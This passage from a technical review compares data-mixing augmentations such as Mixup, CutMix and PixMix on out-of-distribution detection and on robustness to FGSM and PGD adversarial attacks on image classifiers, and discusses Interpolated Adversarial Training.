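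The CutMix and PixMix papers used different networks and outlier sets. The CutMix paper trained a PyramidNet-200 for 300 epochs, while the PixMix paper trained a smaller Wide ResNet with dropout for 100 epochs. For outliers, the CutMix paper used cropped and resized versions of TinyImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN, along with the photograph collection iSUN and two kinds of random noise. The PixMix paper used textures, house numbers, LSUN, photographs of places, computer-generated blobs and two kinds of noise.

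The noise images have a large effect on the CutMix paper's averages.

| Method | Five photograph sets, average AUROC (%) | Uniform noise (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | All seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.2 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 87.3 |
| Cutout | 84.2 | 35.6 | 24.3 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 64.1 | 0.8 | 23.4 | 49.3 |
| CutMix | 92.3 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 94.4 |

An AUROC of 0.8% means the Mixup network was almost always more confident about uniform noise than about real CIFAR-100 images. Noise accounts for more than half of Mixup's deficit against the baseline and nearly all of Cutout's. On photographs alone, Cutout was only two points below the baseline and CutMix was six points above it, but Mixup was still 22 points below.

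Scores on pure noise may also be unstable. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the baseline detected none of the uniform noise, despite its AUROC of 89.2%. Most of the noise images must have had confidence within a narrow band just above the threshold. Thousands of such images provide little more information than one, and a small shift in the band could change the AUROC greatly. The PixMix paper gives only averages for its CIFAR networks, so the two papers can't be compared on the outlier types they share.

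Yun and colleagues conclude that Mixup makes networks more overconfident on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, whereas Thulasidasan and colleagues had concluded that it reduces overconfidence on OOD images and random noise. Both can be partly right, because AUROC depends on how confidence on in-distribution images compares with confidence on outliers. Suppose a network's confidence is 95% on a typical in-distribution image and 75% on a typical outlier. If Mixup lowers these to 70% and 68%, the network is less overconfident on outliers but much worse at separating them from in-distribution images. AUROC scores alone can't show whether confidence changed on in-distribution images, outliers or both.

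### Detection across datasets

The PixMix paper gives a wider comparison that includes Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a separate collection of outliers. The figures are average AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.9 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| Cutout | 91.4 | 74.3 | 81.7 |
| Mixup | 88.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 92.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
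| AugMix | 89.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| PixMix | 97.0 | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.4 | 90.3 | – |

Mixup lowered AUROC on all three datasets, as it did in the CutMix paper. CutMix was close to the baseline except on CIFAR-100, so its large gain with PyramidNet-200 may not carry over to other networks or outliers. AugMix raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

Corruption robustness doesn't guarantee good out-of-distribution detection. The noise-based method EDSR nearly matched PixMix's mCE on ImageNet, but its AUROC was 71.7%, eight points below the baseline.

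PixMix came close to Outlier Exposure at out-of-distribution detection on both CIFAR datasets, which surprised Hendrycks and colleagues. PixMix trains the network to give strange-looking images ordinary labels, so one might expect the network to become worse at detecting strange test images.

In a separate test, Hendrycks and colleagues used PixMix to fine-tune the network trained on photographs of places, raising its average AUROC from 64.2% to 87.6%. Over four fifths of that gain came from the three computer-generated outlier sets, which the network now detected perfectly. On the other four sets, AUROC rose by 14 points for textures, 8.5 for ImageNet photographs, 3 for house numbers and less than 1 for unfamiliar kinds of places. The fine-tuned network was therefore much better at rejecting artificial patterns than at rejecting photographs similar to its training data.

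## Mixing and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier misclassify it. Networks trained with Mixup or CutMix resist a simple one-step attack much better than ordinary networks. Mixup and CutMix bring almost no benefit against attacks that take ten or twenty smaller steps, and AugMix and PixMix bring only a modest one. Mixing has been more useful when added to adversarial training, where it recovers much of the accuracy that such training loses on clean images.

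### One-step and iterated attacks

An attacker normally works within a budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change. With ε = 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of brightness 100 can end up anywhere between 96 and 104. Papers often write this budget as 4/255. Within it, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

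The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $s$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+s\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

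Here Π clips each pixel back into the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes these gradients on the network under attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to that network but can, for example, make the images using a different network and hope they also fool the target.

Small adversarial changes can shift a classifier's score a lot because they all push it in the same direction. Suppose a linear classifier has 150,528 inputs, the number of values in a 224×224 colour image, and every weight is 0.0001 or −0.0001. Changing each input by 4 in the worst direction shifts the score by 4 × 0.0001 × 150,528, or about 60. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only 0.16. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

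### Results from the Mixup and CutMix papers

In the 2017 Mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-101 networks trained on ImageNet, with a maximum perturbation of ε = 4. They used FGSM and an iterated version with ten equal steps. For the black-box tests, they generated adversarial images using one ordinarily trained network and tested them on a second such network and on the Mixup network.

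| Attack | ERM error (%) | Mixup error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 90.7 | 75.2 |
| White-box, ten steps | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Black-box, one step | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Black-box, ten steps | 57.3 | 40.9 |

Under the one-step white-box attack, Mixup raised accuracy from 9.3% with ERM to 24.8%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 2.7 times more robust. Under the ten-step iterated attack, accuracy fell to 0.1% with ERM and 0.4% with Mixup, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither network withstands it. If a prediction also counts as correct when the right class is among the network's top five, Mixup did slightly worse than ERM under the ten-step attack, with 4.2% accuracy against 6.6%.

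The black-box gains are harder to interpret because the attacking network was trained in the same way as the ERM target. Those two networks may therefore share more weaknesses than either shares with the Mixup network. A fairer test would also generate attack images with a second Mixup network.

In the CutMix paper, Yun and colleagues ran a white-box FGSM attack on ResNet-50. Accuracy on the attacked ImageNet images was 8.2% for the baseline, 11.5% with Cutout, 24.4% with Mixup and 31.0% with CutMix. The baseline and Mixup results are close to those in the Mixup paper. Yun and colleagues conclude that CutMix significantly improves robustness to adversarial attacks, but their section on the attack doesn't include the perturbation budget or any result for an iterative attack.

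The 2026 S²-FracMix paper by Islam and colleagues still uses a one-step attack, FGSM. It reports these errors for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100: 88.2% for CutMix, 88.4% for FMix, 82.7% for AutoMix, 80.5% for Puzzle Mix, 75.7% for AdAutoMix and 72.5% for S²-FracMix. The comparison doesn't include a model trained without mixing, and the main text doesn't report any iterated attack. Given how Mixup performed against a ten-step attack in 2017, these differences are weak evidence of robustness.

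### The bound on the adversarial loss

Theory suggests that Mixup should help against small attacks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues compare their second-order expansion of the Mixup loss with a similar expansion of the adversarial loss, which is the average loss after an attacker has altered every training image. They prove that the Mixup expansion is at least as large as the adversarial one for attacks up to a certain size, so making the Mixup loss small also makes the adversarial loss small.

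The linear case shows where the attack size comes from. Take two classes, the logistic loss and the score $f(x)=\theta^\top x$, and let the attacker move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$. The worst move changes the score by $r\lVert\theta\rVert$. To second order, the loss on one image becomes

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(r)\approx\ell+r\,|p-y|\,\lVert\theta\rVert+\frac{r^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

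where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. Now suppose that the average training image is zero and that the classifier gets this image right. With $a$ as the partner's weight in the expansion, Mixup's first penalty contributes

$$\mathbb{E}[a]\,|p-y|\,|\theta^\top x|$$

for this image, and its gradient penalty contributes at least

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a]^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(\theta^\top x)^2$$

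The two Mixup terms match the two adversarial terms when

$$r=\mathbb{E}[a]\,\frac{|\theta^\top x|}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

At α = 1, $\mathbb{E}[a]$ is one third, so the bound covers attacks that move an image up to a third of the way to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other. An attack that small can raise a linear classifier's loss on a training image but can't change the prediction.

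The largest attack the bound covers also depends on the trained classifier, whereas adversarial training fixes the attack size in advance. On CIFAR images with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.43. For the bound to cover this attack at α = 1, the image must be at least 1.3 from the decision boundary, which the theorem does not guarantee.

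The result extends to fully connected networks with ReLU activations or max-pooling, provided that they have no bias terms and classify every training image correctly. Without bias terms, the score of such a network equals its input gradient multiplied by the input, so the same algebra works. The theorem doesn't cover the ResNets in the experiments, which have bias terms. It concerns the approximate Mixup loss on training images, not the exact loss or accuracy on test images.

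For networks, the attack size depends on the cosine of the angle between each data point and its gradient. Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured this cosine for a small ReLU network trained on 100 artificial points with ten input values each. The smallest cosine rose from about 0.00002 before training to 0.06 afterwards, and several points had values above 0.8. At α = 1, a cosine of 0.06 corresponds to an attack that moves a point by 2% of its length, and a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to 27%. Photographs have thousands of input values, and directions in spaces with that many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular, so their cosines may be much smaller.

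Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude only that Mixup by itself can help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step. In their experiment, they used FGSM to attack 1,000 pictures of house numbers, and the network trained with Mixup was more accurate than the one trained without it.

### Twenty steps with a smaller budget

In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues attacked CIFAR networks with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 2/255, half the budget in the Mixup paper. Their comparison again includes AugMix without its consistency loss.

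| Method | CIFAR-10 error under attack (%) | CIFAR-100 error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Cutout | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Mixup | 93.3 | 97.4 |
| CutMix | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| AutoAugment | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| AugMix | 86.8 | 95.6 |
| PixMix | 82.1 | 92.9 |

Mixup and CutMix were both slightly worse than the baseline, losing the advantage they show under FGSM. PixMix did best, roughly doubling the baseline's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8.7% to 17.9%, but it still misclassified more than four out of five images. These error rates are lower bounds, because a stronger attack with the same budget could only find more mistakes.

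On ImageNet, the same attack reduced accuracy to zero for every method that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, including PixMix. The small gains on CIFAR therefore don't carry over to larger images and more classes.

Corruption robustness was a poor predictor of error under attack. AutoAugment lowered the CIFAR-10-C error from 26.4% to 22.2% but raised the error under attack. PixMix with black-and-white fractals did much better than the baseline on CIFAR-100-C, but its error under attack was higher than the baseline's, at 98.2%. PixMix with only feature visualizations had the lowest error under attack of any picture set, at 91.5%, possibly because a feature visualization is made by adjusting pixels to excite a neuron, which is similar to what an attacker does. Hendrycks and colleagues don't test this explanation.

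### Why small gradients can stop one step

Zhang and colleagues attribute Mixup's robustness to smaller gradients, which they measured at points between training images. But FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it would produce the same image if every value were a tenth as large.

Small gradients protect a network only if they stay small everywhere the attacker can go. The increase in loss can't exceed

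$$\varepsilon\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\nabla_x\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\rVert_1$$

where the norm adds up the absolute gradient values of all the pixels. A small gradient at the original image says little about the rest of this region. It can even mislead a one-step attack, because the sign of a value close to zero can easily change nearby.

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by $u$ and $v$, each between −1 and 1, and that the loss changes by

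$$u+0.1\,v-2uv$$

At the original image, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second. Both are positive, so FGSM moves both pixels up by 1. The loss changes by 1 + 0.1 − 2 = −0.9, which means the attack improves the network's prediction. An iterated attack with steps of 0.25 also begins by moving both pixels up. After that step, the second pixel's gradient is 0.1 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.4, so the attack starts moving that pixel down. After six steps in total, the change is $u=1$ in the first pixel and $v=-1$ in the second, and the loss is 2.9 higher than at the start. The network is not robust, and FGSM failed because it moved the second pixel in the wrong direction.

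Iterated attacks can fail for a similar reason. If a network is so confident that its gradient rounds to exactly zero, PGD starting from the original image has no direction to follow. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, describe how many proposed defences had seemed to work only because they made gradients flat or noisy. This is known as gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. They list several signs of it:

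- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An iterated attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

The 2017 Mixup network does not show the usual signs of gradient masking. White-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones, and ten-step attacks did more than one-step attacks, causing errors on 99.6% of the images even with small perturbations. The network's gradients were informative enough for an attacker to use, so its high accuracy under FGSM reflects a weak attack more than masked gradients.

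An attacker can get around mixup because its gradient penalty is weak for fine pixel patterns, and the attacker needs only one direction in which the network is still very sensitive.

### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Adversarial training deals with the worst direction by finding it during training. For each batch, it attacks the current network and then trains on the attacked images with their correct labels:

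$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

AugMax has the same structure as adversarial training, but its adversary chooses only the blending weights, not the individual pixels. The choice of attack also matters, because networks trained against FGSM remain vulnerable to PGD.

The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on clean images. Lamb and colleagues cite an earlier result in which it raised a network's error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 6.3% to 21.6%. They propose Interpolated Adversarial Training to reduce this drop in accuracy.

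1. Mix a batch of clean images and their labels with Mixup or Manifold Mixup, and compute the loss.
2. Attack the original, unmixed images with PGD.
3. Mix the attacked images and their labels in the same way, and compute the loss.
4. Average the two losses and update the network.

The attack comes before the mixing, so it perturbs real images with one-hot labels. The adversarial training baseline also uses both clean and attacked images, so the difference between the two methods comes from mixing, not from the added clean images.

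On CIFAR-10, clean error was 4.43% without adversarial training, 12.32% with it and 6.45% with Interpolated Adversarial Training, so mixing removed about three quarters of the increase. Lamb and colleagues report that robustness stayed at the level of ordinary adversarial training, including under PGD with up to 1,000 steps and with larger budgets. They also ran black-box attacks to check for gradient masking and found no sign of it. This testing is much stronger than that in the Mixup and CutMix papers, and it supports the narrower conclusion that adversarial training provides the robustness while mixing limits the increase in clean error.

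The method adds little computation to adversarial training, although PGD itself requires a lot because each of its steps needs another pass through the network. Lamb and colleagues contrast the method with an earlier search for more robust network designs, which trained 9,360 candidate networks for ten epochs each.

There are two proposed explanations for why mixing improves the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. One is that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and mixing supplies additional examples. The other is that adversarial training makes a network keep too much detail about each image, while mixing makes it discard more.

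To test the second explanation, Lamb and colleagues froze each trained network's features and trained a small two-layer network to predict random yes-or-no labels from them. Features that keep more detail about individual images make this easier. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The accuracies on 10,000 images were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy without mixing (%) | Accuracy with Manifold Mixup (%) |
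|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.1 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial training | 97.0 | 71.0 |

Manifold Mixup made the random labels much harder to fit, with or without adversarial training. But adversarial training still raised the accuracy by 6.8 points with mixing, compared with 4.9 points without it. Mixing doesn't seem to prevent adversarial training from affecting the features. With mixing, the features keep far less detail to begin with, which leaves more room for that effect. The experiment doesn't show that the loss of detail improves clean accuracy, since mixing also changes the training examples.
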